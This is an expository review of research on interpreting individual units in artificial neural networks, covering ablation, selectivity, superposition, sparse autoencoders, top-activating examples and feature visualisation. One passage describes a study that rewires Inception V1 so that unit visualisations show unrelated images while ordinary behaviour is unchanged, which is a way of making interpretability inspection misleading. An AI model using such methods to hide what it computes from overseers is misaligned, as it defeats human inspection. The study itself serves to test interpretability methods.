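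Removing several units at once can also expose redundancy, but there are too many combinations to try them all. A layer of 256 units has 32,640 pairs and about 2.8 million groups of three. For each class, Zhou and colleagues instead removed the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy for that class, then repeated this with the remaining units. Removing five units this way lowered accuracy for the class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing randomly chosen units made almost no difference.

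The effect of removing a unit depends partly on how redundant the rest of the network is, and that redundancy depends on what the network has learned. Morcos and colleagues trained some networks on images with randomly shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise. As units were progressively removed, these networks lost accuracy faster than networks trained on the true labels. The researchers also compared 200 networks with the same design and training images. The five that did best on new images withstood removals better than the five that did worst.

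Removing a unit can also do damage even if the unit carries no useful information. Suppose one unit has an activity of 10 for every image, and a second has an activity of 4 if the image contains a wheel and 0 otherwise. A readout that adds them gets 14 or 10, so a threshold of 12 detects wheels perfectly. If an experimenter fixes the first unit at zero, the total never exceeds 4 and the readout never detects a wheel. But the first unit carries no information about wheels, and because its activity never varies, it can't help a decoder cancel noise as some untuned neurons do. Removing it does harm only because the readout then gets totals that never occur in the intact network. Fixing the unit at its average of 10 would do no harm.

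Fixing units at their average activity can do more damage than fixing them at zero, as Morcos and colleagues found in one of their networks. This may be because many units are inactive most of the time. For example, a unit with an activity of 10 for one image in ten and 0 for the rest has an average of 1, a value it never takes.

The same problem arises in brains, because silencing one area can disturb others that depend on its signals. Jeurissen and colleagues note that a loss of function after inactivation therefore need not mean that the silenced tissue performed that function. They add that if behaviour survives, the tissue may still have contributed to it before other neurons took over. An artificial network does not compensate in this way during a test, because its connections stay fixed unless someone trains it further. With further training, it may recover much of its accuracy. *Ablation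 Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* reports that a network could regain all but 4 percentage points of its accuracy after losing about 80% of the units in its most important layers.

### Training networks to be less selective

An ablation tests a network that learned its task with the missing unit in place, so it cannot show whether the network needed to develop such a unit. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, therefore changed the training itself. An image classifier normally learns by reducing a measure of its errors. They made it reduce

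classification error − *α* × average selectivity

where selectivity is the measure from the 2018 study. A positive *α* rewards selective units, and a negative *α* penalises them.

| Network | Change in average selectivity | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, 200 classes | from 0.35 to 0.22 | rose from 51.6% to 53.6% |
| ResNet18, 200 classes | from 0.35 to 0.12 | no detectable change |
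| ResNet20, 10 classes | about 2.5 times lower | no detectable change |
| ResNet20, 10 classes | about 20 times lower | fell by about 2 points |
| VGG16, 10 classes | about 10 times lower | fell by about 1 point |
| ResNet18, 200 classes | increased, with *α* = 5 | fell to about 25% |

In ResNet18, even the smallest reward for selectivity that they tried significantly lowered accuracy.

The penalised networks might have moved their selectivity into weighted combinations of units, where the penalty would not detect it. Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective combinations and found that their selectivity had also fallen, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it hardly changed. Some selectivity near the output is unavoidable because the network has to classify its input.

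These results are strong evidence that image classifiers can do well without many class-selective units. But an ordinary network may still use the ones it has, and removing the bed unit did considerable damage. The results also provide little evidence about preferred stimuli in general. A unit sharply tuned to vertical edges, for example, would have a class selectivity close to zero, because pictures of every class contain vertical edges. According to Leavitt and Morcos, a 2018 study by Ukita found that removing units highly selective for orientation did more damage than removing less selective ones.

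Early results from language networks were mixed. Leavitt and Morcos describe a 2019 study by Dalvi and colleagues in which removing units selective for linguistic features did more damage than removing less selective units. But when Donnelly and Roegiest removed a "sentiment neuron" the same year, the effects on performance were ambiguous.

### Place cells in networks that never learned to navigate

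Several well-known types of cell in and around the hippocampus are named for what makes them fire. Place cells fire when an animal is in a particular location, head-direction cells when it faces a particular way, and border cells when it is near a wall. Luo, Mok and Love, in *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, looked for units that respond in these ways in artificial networks designed to recognise objects. They gave the networks pictures of a virtual room, taken from 289 locations, facing 24 directions at each.

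Many units met the usual criteria for place, head-direction or border cells, often for more than one type, even in untrained networks with random connections. A linear decoder could use the units' activity to estimate the viewer's location, heading and distance from the nearest wall, including at locations not used to fit the decoder.

Luo, Mok and Love then ranked the units by how well they met the criteria for each type, excluded the highest-ranked ones, and fitted a new decoder to the rest. Decoding hardly got worse, even when they excluded a large proportion of these units, and excluding the same number of random units had a similar effect. Because they fitted a new decoder each time, the result shows that the remaining units carry much the same information, but not what would happen to a system that already relied on the excluded units.

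In the reviews published with *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, reviewers also objected that rodents' place and head-direction cells persist in the dark, when a network that processes only images would have no input. They noted that most of the network's spatial units also depended on the direction of view, so an apparent border cell might be responding to one wall seen from one angle. They added that the case for place cells rests partly on experiments that manipulated these cells in animals.

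Luo, Mok and Love respond that they intended the networks as a baseline for researchers to rule out before giving a newly discovered cell type a special role, not as models of the brain. The networks work well as a baseline because they show that a unit can meet the criteria for a place cell without belonging to a system for navigation. The claim that such cells are superfluous needs a stricter test. One reviewer suggests having a network navigate and then removing its spatially tuned units.

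## Is a polysemantic unit the same thing as a mixed-selective neuron?

Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of artificial networks, often treat the two terms as synonyms. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, say that neurons with mixed selectivity represent several unrelated features, which is the usual definition of polysemanticity. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, join the two terms with a slash.

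A polysemantic unit has mixed selectivity in the broad sense, because its response depends on more than one thing. But the best-known explanations of the two are almost opposites. Rigotti and colleagues argued that neurons mix variables nonlinearly to give the population more dimensions. The leading explanation of polysemanticity, superposition, is that a network has too few dimensions for everything it represents, so its features share them.

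### Three features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied this idea in small artificial networks. A feature here is a property of the input, such as the presence of a dog. Each feature has a direction in the space of unit activities, and the activities are a weighted sum of these directions:

**h** = *f*₁**w**₁ + *f*₂**w**₂ + *f*₃**w**₃ + …

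Here **h** lists the units' activities, **w**₁ is the direction of the first feature, and *f*₁ is the strength of that feature, which is zero when the feature is absent. If there are more features than units, some directions must overlap.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives the example of three features in two dimensions, with directions 120° apart. The directions could be (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), where the two numbers are the activities of units 1 and 2. A linear readout of feature 2 along its own direction multiplies unit 1's activity by −0.5 and unit 2's by 0.87, then adds the results.

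| Features present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Linear readout of feature 2 | Same readout, negatives set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.87 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.5 | −0.87 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 and 3 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The readout should be 1 when feature 2 is present and 0 otherwise. It gives −0.5 when only feature 1 or only feature 3 is present, an error called interference. A ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, removes this error. The ReLU cannot help when all three features are present, because the units are then silent, just as they are when no features are present.

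Superposition therefore works well only if features are sparse, meaning each is usually absent. The next table shows how much of one feature's variance each readout explains if the three features occur independently and equally often.

| How often each feature is present | Best linear readout | Readout with ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67% | 25% |
| 30% | 67% | 72% |
| 10% | 67% | 94% |
| 1% | 67% | 99.5% |

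Elhage and colleagues found that training can produce such arrangements. They trained small networks to compress 20 features into five dimensions and then reconstruct them. A purely linear network always kept the five most important features. A network with a ReLU at its output did the same when the features were always present. As the features became sparser, it represented more than five, at first by giving pairs of features exactly opposite directions. But the researchers had made up the data, so they knew the features in advance, and they say it is very unclear how far the results apply to real networks.

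### Fewer dimensions or more

In the experiments on mixed selectivity, every variable matters on every trial. For example, each trial in Rigotti and colleagues' study had a first object, a second object and a task. In superposition, by contrast, most features are absent from most inputs, and this sparsity makes the overlap between features tolerable.

The two ideas also differ in the kind of mixing. Unit 1 in the first table has the response

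*h*₁ = *f*₁ − 0.5*f*₂ − 0.5*f*₃

The unit's response is a sum of separate effects, so the unit has linear mixed selectivity. That kind of selectivity did not produce the extra dimensions in the monkeys' prefrontal cortex. Superposition fits three features into two dimensions, whereas adding neuron *ab* to neurons *a* and *b* spreads two variables over three dimensions.

The distinction is harder to see in recordings. If unit 1 passes its activity through a ReLU, as many artificial neurons do, its response is 1 to feature 1 alone, 0 to feature 2 alone and 0.5 to both. Feature 2 now lowers the response only when feature 1 is present, so the unit has nonlinear mixed selectivity. An experimenter who finds such a response cannot tell from it whether the task requires the combination or the network only has fewer units than features.

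### Polysemantic units with room to spare

A unit can also be polysemantic when the network has enough dimensions for every feature. Suppose two units represent two features, one each. Turning both features' directions by 45° gives

*h*₁ = 0.71*f*₁ − 0.71*f*₂ and *h*₂ = 0.71*f*₁ + 0.71*f*₂

Both units now respond to both features, but the feature directions are still at right angles, so a linear readout can recover *f*₁ exactly as 0.71*h*₁ + 0.71*h*₂, without interference from the other feature. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by the overlap between feature directions and by whether a decoder can recover the features, not by how single units respond.

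Elhage and colleagues explain why features might nevertheless line up with units. Applying a function such as a ReLU to each unit separately makes the units' directions different from other directions in the layer's activation space. Without such a function, one could rotate the space and adjust the next layer to compensate, so there is no reason to expect any single unit to be interpretable.

Other kinds of mixing do make recovery harder. In *Neural Population Coding of Multiple Stimuli* (2014), Orhan and Ma studied neurons whose responses mix two stimuli and found that the harm depends mainly on how similarly the population responds to changes in each stimulus. For example, suppose two units' activities are 0.7*s*₁ + 0.3*s*₂ and 0.3*s*₁ + 0.7*s*₂, each with independent noise. The readout that recovers *s*₁ is 1.75 times the first unit minus 0.75 times the second, and its noise is 1.9 times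 that of a single unit. With the 45° rotation, the readout's noise equals that of a single unit.

Two features can also end up in one unit by chance. Lecomte and colleagues (2024), in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, call this incidental polysemanticity. A preliminary report, *Incidental polysemanticity*, shows how it works in a small network with *n* features and *m* units, where *m* is at least *n*. The connections start random, and a penalty on activity then tends to concentrate each feature in the unit that responded to it most strongly at the start. The probability that two given features start with the same strongest-responding unit is 1/*m*.

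If both features push that unit in the same direction, they interfere, and training drives at least one of them out. If they push it in opposite directions, positive activity can stand for one feature and negative activity for the other, and nothing in training separates them. This happens about half the time, so the expected number of shared units is roughly

*n*(*n* − 1)/2 × 1/*m* × 1/2 ≈ *n*²/4*m*

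For 256 features, that means about 64 shared units in a network of 256, and about 4 in a network of 4,096. The experiments followed this formula fairly closely. To bring the expected number below one, the network would need more than 16,000 units, although 256 would be enough to give each feature its own.

Each input to these networks contained only one feature, so features could share a unit without penalty. A commenter on the report predicted that polysemanticity would fall sharply if features occurred together. The researchers replied that most unrelated features rarely occur together, but agreed that someone should test the prediction.

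*Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) describes another route, in which a trained network represents each feature by a set of neurons and the sets overlap, even when there are fewer features than neurons. Some units may only look polysemantic. According to *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026), measures of superposition can count a shared word as a mixture of meanings. A unit that responds to "bank" in texts about both money and rivers may be responding only to the word, even though it seems to mix two concepts. As with mixed selectivity, whether a unit counts as polysemantic depends on which variables the researcher chooses.

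### What is lost by splitting a conjunction

A researcher who separates mixed features recovers what the network represents, provided that units mix them only to save space. If the network uses the combination itself, separating it into parts removes something its computation depends on.

The exclusive-or example shows how much can be lost. Suppose a researcher replaces the activity of neuron *ab* with the best possible sum of separate effects of *a* and *b*. If the four conditions are equally common, this sum is

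−0.25 + 0.5*a* + 0.5*b*

It explains two thirds of the variance in the neuron's activity, but the readout that computed the exclusive-or, *a* + *b* − 2*ab*, now gives 0.5 in all four conditions.

A simulation in *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* shows the same difference between storing variables and combining them. A population of mixed neurons encoded the exclusive-or of two cues more accurately than an equally large population of pure neurons, but encoded each cue less accurately.

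Some combinations matter even outside such tasks. *From superposition to sparse codes* gives the example of a blue triangle beside a red square. If a network only adds the directions for "blue", "triangle", "red" and "square", the total is the same as for a blue square beside a red triangle. Representing which colour belongs to which shape therefore requires something beyond the sum. Units for conjunctions such as "blue triangle" are one of the possible solutions.

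A unit can also take part in compression and computation at once. Shi and colleagues describe a design by Hänni and colleagues for computing whether any two of many features are both present. Each unit receives signals from a random set of features, subtracts 1 from their sum and applies a ReLU. A unit connected to features 1, 2 and 3, for example, has the response

max(0, *f*₁ + *f*₂ + *f*₃ − 1)

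If each feature is either 0 or 1, the unit's activity is 0 when only one feature is present and 1 when any two are. To detect features 1 and 2 together, a readout averages the units connected to both. Each unit is polysemantic because it helps detect many pairs, and it has nonlinear mixed selectivity because it responds to combinations. The design works because features are sparse, so other pairs seldom activate the same units.

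However, Hänni and colleagues also showed that all such pairs can be read from suitable random networks. Decoding *ab* from a trained network is therefore weak evidence that the network computes *ab* for a purpose.

### What a sparse autoencoder assumes

Researchers often use sparse autoencoders to look for features in superposition. An encoder first turns the activities **h** into a longer list of latents,

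**z** = ReLU(**Uh** + **c**)

where training sets the weights **U** and the constants **c**. A decoder then adds up the latents' directions, the columns of a matrix **D**, to reconstruct the activities as **Dz**. Training reduces

|**h** − **Dz**|² + *λ*(*z*₁ + *z*₂ + …)

The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second encourages the autoencoder to use few latents at a time. The method therefore assumes, as the superposition hypothesis does, that many sparse features each have a direction and add linearly.

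Even when that picture is right, the encoder may not recover the features exactly. In the example with three features, using their directions for both the encoder and the decoder gives the right latents when one feature is present, but when two are present, each latent is 0.5 instead of 1. No choice of **U** and **c** gives the right latents for every input with up to two features. A slower method that searches for the sparsest exact combination would succeed. *From superposition to sparse codes* similarly attributes some failures of sparse autoencoders to their simple encoders.

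The autoencoder can represent a conjunction such as "red triangle" with a single latent that has its own direction. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that it may learn such a latent even when the network treats colour and shape separately. Suppose the directions for "red" and "triangle" are at right angles and have length 1. Two separate latents represent a red triangle with a total activity of 2, while a single latent along the diagonal needs only 1.41. The reconstruction is equally good, so the penalty on total activity favours the single latent. A latent for a conjunction is therefore not evidence that the network itself uses the conjunction.

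The autoencoder's size also affects which parts it finds. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained a second sparse autoencoder on the directions of the first one's latents. For example, it broke a latent for "Einstein" into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". This shows that latents can be divided further, but the directions alone cannot show whether the network uses "Einstein" as a whole.

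Changing several latents together can bring us closer to an answer. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) removes or keeps different subsets of latents and measures the effect on the model's behaviour. The decoder adds the latents linearly, but later layers can make their effects reinforce, suppress or depend on one another. A list of each latent's separate effect would leave out these interactions.

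### Directions compared with single units

Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues looked for signs of superposition in both artificial networks and brains. They recorded 256 units in an early layer of an image classifier, then used k-means to group the images by the activity they evoked, and took the centre of each cluster as a direction. They used an automatic measure to score each unit and each direction by how visually similar its five top-activating images were.

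The directions scored higher than the units and were also more predictable in a second test, in which a program used nine top-activating images to choose which of two new images would produce more activity. The advantage remained when the images came from the middle of the activity range, so it did not depend only on the strongest responses.

The team found similar results at 449 recording sites in the inferotemporal cortex of macaques, in 159 neurons from a face-selective area, and in human brain scans. They consider this consistent with superposition and suggest that the brain might use it too.

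But a rotation would also make some directions more interpretable than single units. The main comparison used 256 directions and 256 units, so its result does not require more features than dimensions. K-means may also favour the directions, because it groups images that evoke similar activity, and such images often look alike. Klindt and colleagues found that directions were more interpretable than units even in untrained networks, so at least part of the advantage does not come from learned features. Their results are better evidence that single units are often the wrong elements to describe than that the features are in superposition.

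### Selectivity in larger models

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) found in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* that only some units are shared less in larger networks, even though these networks have more units. They studied language models with up to 30 billion parameters and vision models with up to 5 billion, looking for "Rosetta Neurons", which behave alike in separately trained models. They matched two units if each one's activity correlated most strongly with the other's on the same inputs.

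The number of these shared units grew roughly as the total number of units raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. With a power of 0.6, a model with ten times as many units has about four times as many shared ones, so the shared fraction falls to about 40% of what it was. Untrained networks had few matches and no such trend.

The shared units also became more selective as models grew, while the rest stayed mixed. For language models, Dravid and colleagues measured whether a unit's output weights favoured a small set of words. For vision models, they asked GPT-5.4 whether a unit's top 20 images showed a single coherent feature. The researchers acknowledge that both measures are indirect. The first measures which words a unit promotes in the output rather than what activates it, and the second relies on the unit's strongest responses.

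Dravid and colleagues also used a single shared unit that responds to JavaScript to pick out JavaScript code from a collection in several programming languages. On a scale where 1 means the selection contains all the JavaScript and nothing else, the unit scored 0.98. Another unit that responds to JavaScript but has no counterpart in the other model scored 0.09, little better than the 0.06 of a random selection. The label "JavaScript" therefore describes the first unit very well, at least in this collection.

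We should expect some link between being shared and being selective, because a unit with an unusual mixture of features is unlikely to have a close match elsewhere. That alone does not explain why the gap widens in larger models. Dravid and colleagues propose that networks give the most important features their own units and leave a growing number of others in superposition. Their mathematical model predicts both trends, but it assumes superposition and does not test for it.

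### What nobody has measured

Shi and colleagues treat polysemanticity as an observation with several possible causes, and mixed selectivity as a response to combinations of task variables. They recommend that anyone comparing mixed selectivity with superposition state how often the features occur, what kind of readout is available and what the network has to compute. They say researchers have not yet measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained model comes from a shortage of dimensions, rotated features or redundancy caused by noise in training.

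The survey describes suggestive evidence from a 2023 study of language models by Gurnee and colleagues. Single units in early layers responded to a particular compound word and also to unrelated phrases. The summed activity of three such units separated one compound almost perfectly from the other word combinations the researchers observed. Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as superposition, but they did not try to show that the model represents more features than it has units. The three units might instead detect finer features that occur together only in that compound.

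## What do a model unit's top-activating examples leave out?

Researchers usually form their first idea of what an artificial unit responds to by looking at the inputs that activate it most, which they either find in a dataset or synthesise. Both methods are quick, but they show only the top of the unit's activation range.

### Searching a dataset and synthesising an input

A researcher finds a unit's top-activating examples by recording its activation for every input in a dataset and looking at the few inputs with the highest activations. In an image network, the unit is often a channel, a filter that the network applies at every position in the image, so the researcher may average its activation over all positions. In a language model, the unit has a separate activation for each token (a word or part of a word).

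The top ten of 50,000 images are 0.02% of the dataset. They leave out every image that activates the unit moderately, weakly or negatively, and anything the dataset does not contain. They also don't show which features excite the unit and which merely appear alongside those features. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) attributes many of the method's problems to the fact that the examples show correlation, not causation.

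Feature visualisation synthesises the input instead. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) starts from random noise and adjusts it step by step to increase the unit's response, as neuroscientists later did with digital twins. Without further constraints, this tends to produce noisy patterns that excite the unit strongly but that people can't interpret. Researchers therefore penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, shift or rotate the picture slightly before each step, or use a generator trained on real images. Stronger constraints give more realistic pictures but make it harder to tell what comes from the unit and what comes from the constraint.

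A single synthesised picture can also show too little of what a unit responds to. For one unit, the picture contained eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the unit responded to the tops of dogs' heads. Olah and colleagues then synthesised several pictures at once, with a reward for differences between them. Some had no eyes, and the common element was fur. The dataset examples were consistent with this, and included a spoon with a similar colour and texture. For another unit, the same technique produced pictures of cats, foxes and cars.

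Researchers can search a dataset for examples from the rest of the unit's activation range, whereas optimisation generally produces only examples at the extremes. Neither method shows how later layers use the unit's activity.

### How the dataset can change the answer

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed that a unit's top examples can share a clear pattern in one dataset that disappears in another. They studied the 768 units in the final layer of BERT, an early language model, using 624,712 sentences from four datasets. Unit 221's top sentences from the question-and-answer site Quora asked about the meaning of songs. Its top sentences from Wikipedia passages began with dates and described historical events, and those from novels described someone taking an object out of a pocket or a case.

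To find out how common this was, the researchers had two annotators judge each set of ten sentences without telling them whether the sentences were top examples or a random sample. Annotators also judged top examples for random directions in the layer's activity.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets judged | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Top examples of a unit | 25 | 80% |
| Top examples of a random direction | 33 | 82% |
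| Random sentences | 29 | 14% |

Each unit had 2.5 distinct patterns on average across the four datasets. Random directions had patterns as often as units did, so a coherent set of top examples was not evidence that a unit was special. In image networks, Olah and colleagues found that random directions often seem interpretable too, but less often than single units.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to how sentences are arranged in BERT's activation space. Similar sentences lie close together, so the furthest points in any direction tend to come from one clump and share a topic. The four datasets also occupy different regions, so the furthest clump changes with the dataset. They found that top examples resembled their nearest neighbours more when they showed a pattern than when they didn't. The difference was statistically clear, but the measured overlap was small in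 both cases (0.026 with a pattern and 0.010 without, on a scale from 0 to 1).

Merging the datasets would not solve the problem. The researchers found that the ranges of a unit's top ten activations in two datasets overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the other 62%, all ten sentences from one dataset activated the unit more than any from the other, so a merged top ten would show only one dataset's pattern.

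The researchers found more stable patterns when they looked at the whole range of activations. They divided each dataset into five levels of activation and checked whether common words became steadily more or less frequent from one level to the next. In a single dataset, 23–30% of unit-word pairs showed such a trend, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. The trend appeared in all four datasets for 1.9% of pairs, far more than chance would produce if the datasets were independent. Some BERT units are therefore consistently related to particular words, although their top ten sentences may not reveal this.

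Newer results do not always change with the dataset. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) examined a latent in Llama 3.1 8B that seemed to signal hallucination, meaning unsupported statements by the model. Its top examples in 10,000 samples of chatbot conversations matched the description from a more specialised dataset, though this check covered only one latent. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) notes that the choice of dataset also limits which latents researchers can examine, because some may have too few activating examples in it.

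### Can people predict a unit from its extremes?

If extreme examples explain a unit, people who have seen them should be able to predict its response to new inputs. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this with Inception V1, an image classifier, in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least. They were then shown two new photographs, one from the top of the unit's range and one from the bottom, and chose which would activate it more.

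Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, made the task more demanding. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a unit and covered a different square in each. The 323 online participants had to choose the copy that still activated the unit more, so they had to know which part of the photograph mattered.

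| Task | Synthesised examples | Natural examples | No examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two photographs | 82% correct | 92% | close to 50% |
| Choose between two covered copies | 68% | 66–67% | 60% |

Synthesised images helped in both tasks, but they were worse than photographs in the first and not significantly better in the second. This counts against the main argument for synthesis, which is that it isolates the cause of a unit's response. People also did fairly well on the second task without examples, perhaps by guessing that the main object mattered, so the examples added only 6 to 8 points.

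Showing the least activating images helped too. In a second experiment by Borowski and colleagues, participants who saw one strongly activating photograph were right 73% of the time, compared with 91% for those who saw nine from each extreme. Some of that gain came from seeing more examples, but three participants said the least activating images had been important to their decisions.

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel then asked whether larger models have units that are easier to explain. They collected more than 130,000 responses about 767 units in nine models with 6.8 million to 89 million parameters. With natural examples, people were right about 80% of the time for every model. None of the newer models was easier to explain than Inception V1, and some seemed harder. Dravid and colleagues later found that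 some units do become more selective in larger models, but the share of such units shrinks as models grow, so a random sample could easily miss the trend.

The 80% figure also depended on an easy test, in which the new photographs came from the extremes of each unit's range. For two of the models, the researchers repeated the test with photographs from the 99th, 95th and 85th percentiles, while still using the most extreme images as examples. Accuracy fell sharply even at the 99th percentile, where people shown synthesised examples performed close to chance. The units that were easiest to predict at the extremes were not reliably the easiest in the harder tests.

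The distribution of activations had a single peak and tapered off smoothly, without a separate bump for the strongest responses. The researchers take this as a sign that the easier and harder photographs belonged to the same kind of behaviour. But several features with overlapping ranges could also produce a smooth distribution.

### Visualisations unrelated to ordinary behaviour

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, altered a network so that a unit's visualisation had nothing to do with its response to photographs. They began with a unit that responds to feathers, with activation *F*, and another that responds to doughnuts, with activation *D*. They also trained a classifier whose output *E* is 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image from any stage of feature visualisation. The new unit's activation is, in simplified form,

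*A* = ReLU(*D* − *kE*) + ReLU(*F* − *k*(1 − *E*))

where *k* is a large constant. For a photograph, the first term is zero and the unit responds to feathers. During feature visualisation, the second term is zero and the search produces a doughnut. The researchers did this throughout the final layer of Inception V1, and the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

They also made the visualisations of all 512 units in one layer of another network nearly identical, without changing the network's accuracy. This method needed no classifier. It added units that stay inactive for ordinary images but respond to visualisations, which usually produce much higher activations than any photograph.

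Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a circuit, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested the unaltered Inception V1. They synthesised a picture for each class the network recognises and compared the activity it caused in every layer with the activity caused by photographs. In the first two thirds of the layers, photographs of a class were about as similar to photographs of other classes as to the visualisation of their own class, and their similarity to the visualisation rose only in the last third. The researchers conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how the network processes natural images. This goes somewhat too far. People could use visualisations to predict responses to photographs with 82% accuracy, so the visualisations evidently carry some information about a unit, even if they activate it through an unusual path in the network.

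The study also proves that a unit's highest and lowest activations, together with the inputs that produce them, do not generally determine its other responses. This is true even for simple linear units. Suppose each of two pixels can range from 0 to 1, and two units have the responses

*r*₁ = 0.9*x*₁ + 0.1*x*₂ and *r*₂ = 0.1*x*₁ + 0.9*x*₂

Both units reach their maximum of 1 when both pixels are 1 and their minimum of 0 when both pixels are 0. But when only the first pixel is on, the first unit's activation is 0.9 and the second's is 0.1. The preferred image described the linear neuron in V1 well because all the images had equal contrast, so the best image had to reflect the relative sizes of the weights. The theorem rules out a guarantee, but trained units may still behave more regularly than it requires. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to suggest hypotheses, not to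 confirm them.

### Curve detectors over their whole range

The most thorough case for describing units by their preferred stimuli concerns a family of ten units in an early layer of Inception V1. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) argue that each unit responds to curves of a particular orientation. They rotated images that activated these units and measured tuning curves, as a physiologist would. Each unit's response had a roughly bell-shaped peak around its preferred orientation. As one unit's response fell, another's rose, so together they covered the full range of orientations.

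The researchers then examined one unit, 3b:379, at every level of activation. Many of its strongest examples were clocks, so someone looking only at these might have called it a clock detector. The rest of the range supported the curve explanation:

| Input to the unit's ReLU | Typical images |
|---|---|
| Strongly positive | Curves at the preferred orientation |
| Weakly positive | Curves that were too flat, slightly rotated or otherwise imperfect |
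| Near zero | Mostly straight lines or images without arcs |
| Strongly negative | Curves more than 45° from the preferred orientation |

Cammarata also labelled more than 800 images by hand without seeing the unit's activations, and the labels matched its activity well. Drawings of curves, whose shape and colour the researchers could control, activated the unit up to 24 standard deviations above its average. Colour and brightness made little difference, but tiny changes in orientation or curvature sometimes had large effects, which one would not expect from a smooth tuning curve.

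Unit 3b:379 was active in only 11% of cases, and usually weakly. To judge how much each level of activation mattered, the researchers multiplied it by its probability. For example, if a unit's activation is 100 for one input in 1,000 and 2 for one input in 10, the strong responses contribute 0.1 to its average and the weak ones 0.2. For 3b:379, curves and imperfect curves together contributed 55% of the average.

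That leaves 45% for images that Cammarata had put in other categories. The researchers attribute this to labelling mistakes and to noisy images that activate the unit by accident. When they visualised which parts of these images had excited the unit, they often found subtle curves. Their explanation is plausible, but they were looking for curves, and only one person had labelled the images, for one unit. "Curve detector" is still a good description of 3b:379, and much better supported than a label based on its top examples alone.

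The original family of curve detectors also had gaps between its preferred orientations. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used the same kind of drawings and tuning curves to find sparse-autoencoder latents that fill some of these gaps.

### Negative activations in language models

The strongly negative images help explain how a curve detector works, but its ReLU turns every negative value into zero, so later layers cannot tell them from other images that leave it inactive. Many modern language models instead use smooth functions such as SiLU:

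SiLU(*x*) = *x* / (1 + e^(−*x*))

A weighted sum of −1 gives −0.27 and a sum of −3 gives −0.14, so later layers can distinguish them. Many models also multiply this result by a second weighted sum of the unit's inputs, which can be positive or negative. If the first sum is 3, the unit's activation is 5.7 when the second sum is 2 and −5.7 when the second sum is −2. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) points out that the unit adds its output to the model's internal state when the activation is positive and subtracts it when the activation is negative. A list of the most positive examples would show only the additions.

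In *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) tested whether models use negative inputs to the smooth function. In each layer of three language models, they selected the 1% of units whose inputs were distributed least like a bell curve. They set these units' negative inputs to zero and left the positive ones unchanged. The models became much worse at predicting text and at preferring grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones.

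To check that this was not just general damage, the researchers did the same to units with more ordinary distributions until the model predicted text equally badly. In Llama 3.1 8B, they had to alter about 40% of the units. Grammar remained largely intact, but errors on other tests, such as science questions and reading comprehension, rose by about 11 percentage points, compared with 4 when they altered the original 1%. This is good evidence that negative values in a few units matter for grammar. But the researchers chose unusual units and altered many together, so the experiment does not show how often an individual unit's negative range has its own meaning.

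A positive activation can also depend on the absence of something, a problem that *What is Missing?* (2026) addresses. Suppose a unit responds to roads without cars. Its top examples would show empty roads, and a researcher might label it "roads" without noticing that the unit stops responding when a car is added.

### Sampling from the rest of the range

Weak positive activations can give a different impression of a unit than its strongest ones. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) generated images that activated one visual feature to different degrees. Images with high activations consistently contained a tennis ball, while those with lower activations showed green surfaces and lines like those of a tennis court, often without a clear ball. "Tennis ball" therefore describes only the strongest responses, though "tennis" might cover both. This is one illustrative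 example, and the images were synthetic.

*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) describes a way to study a latent's whole range of activations without a written label. The method divides the activations into ten equal groups, takes four texts from one group and adds a fifth that does not activate the latent. A language model then has to find the odd one out. Repeating this for each group shows whether weakly activating texts have as much in common as strongly activating ones.

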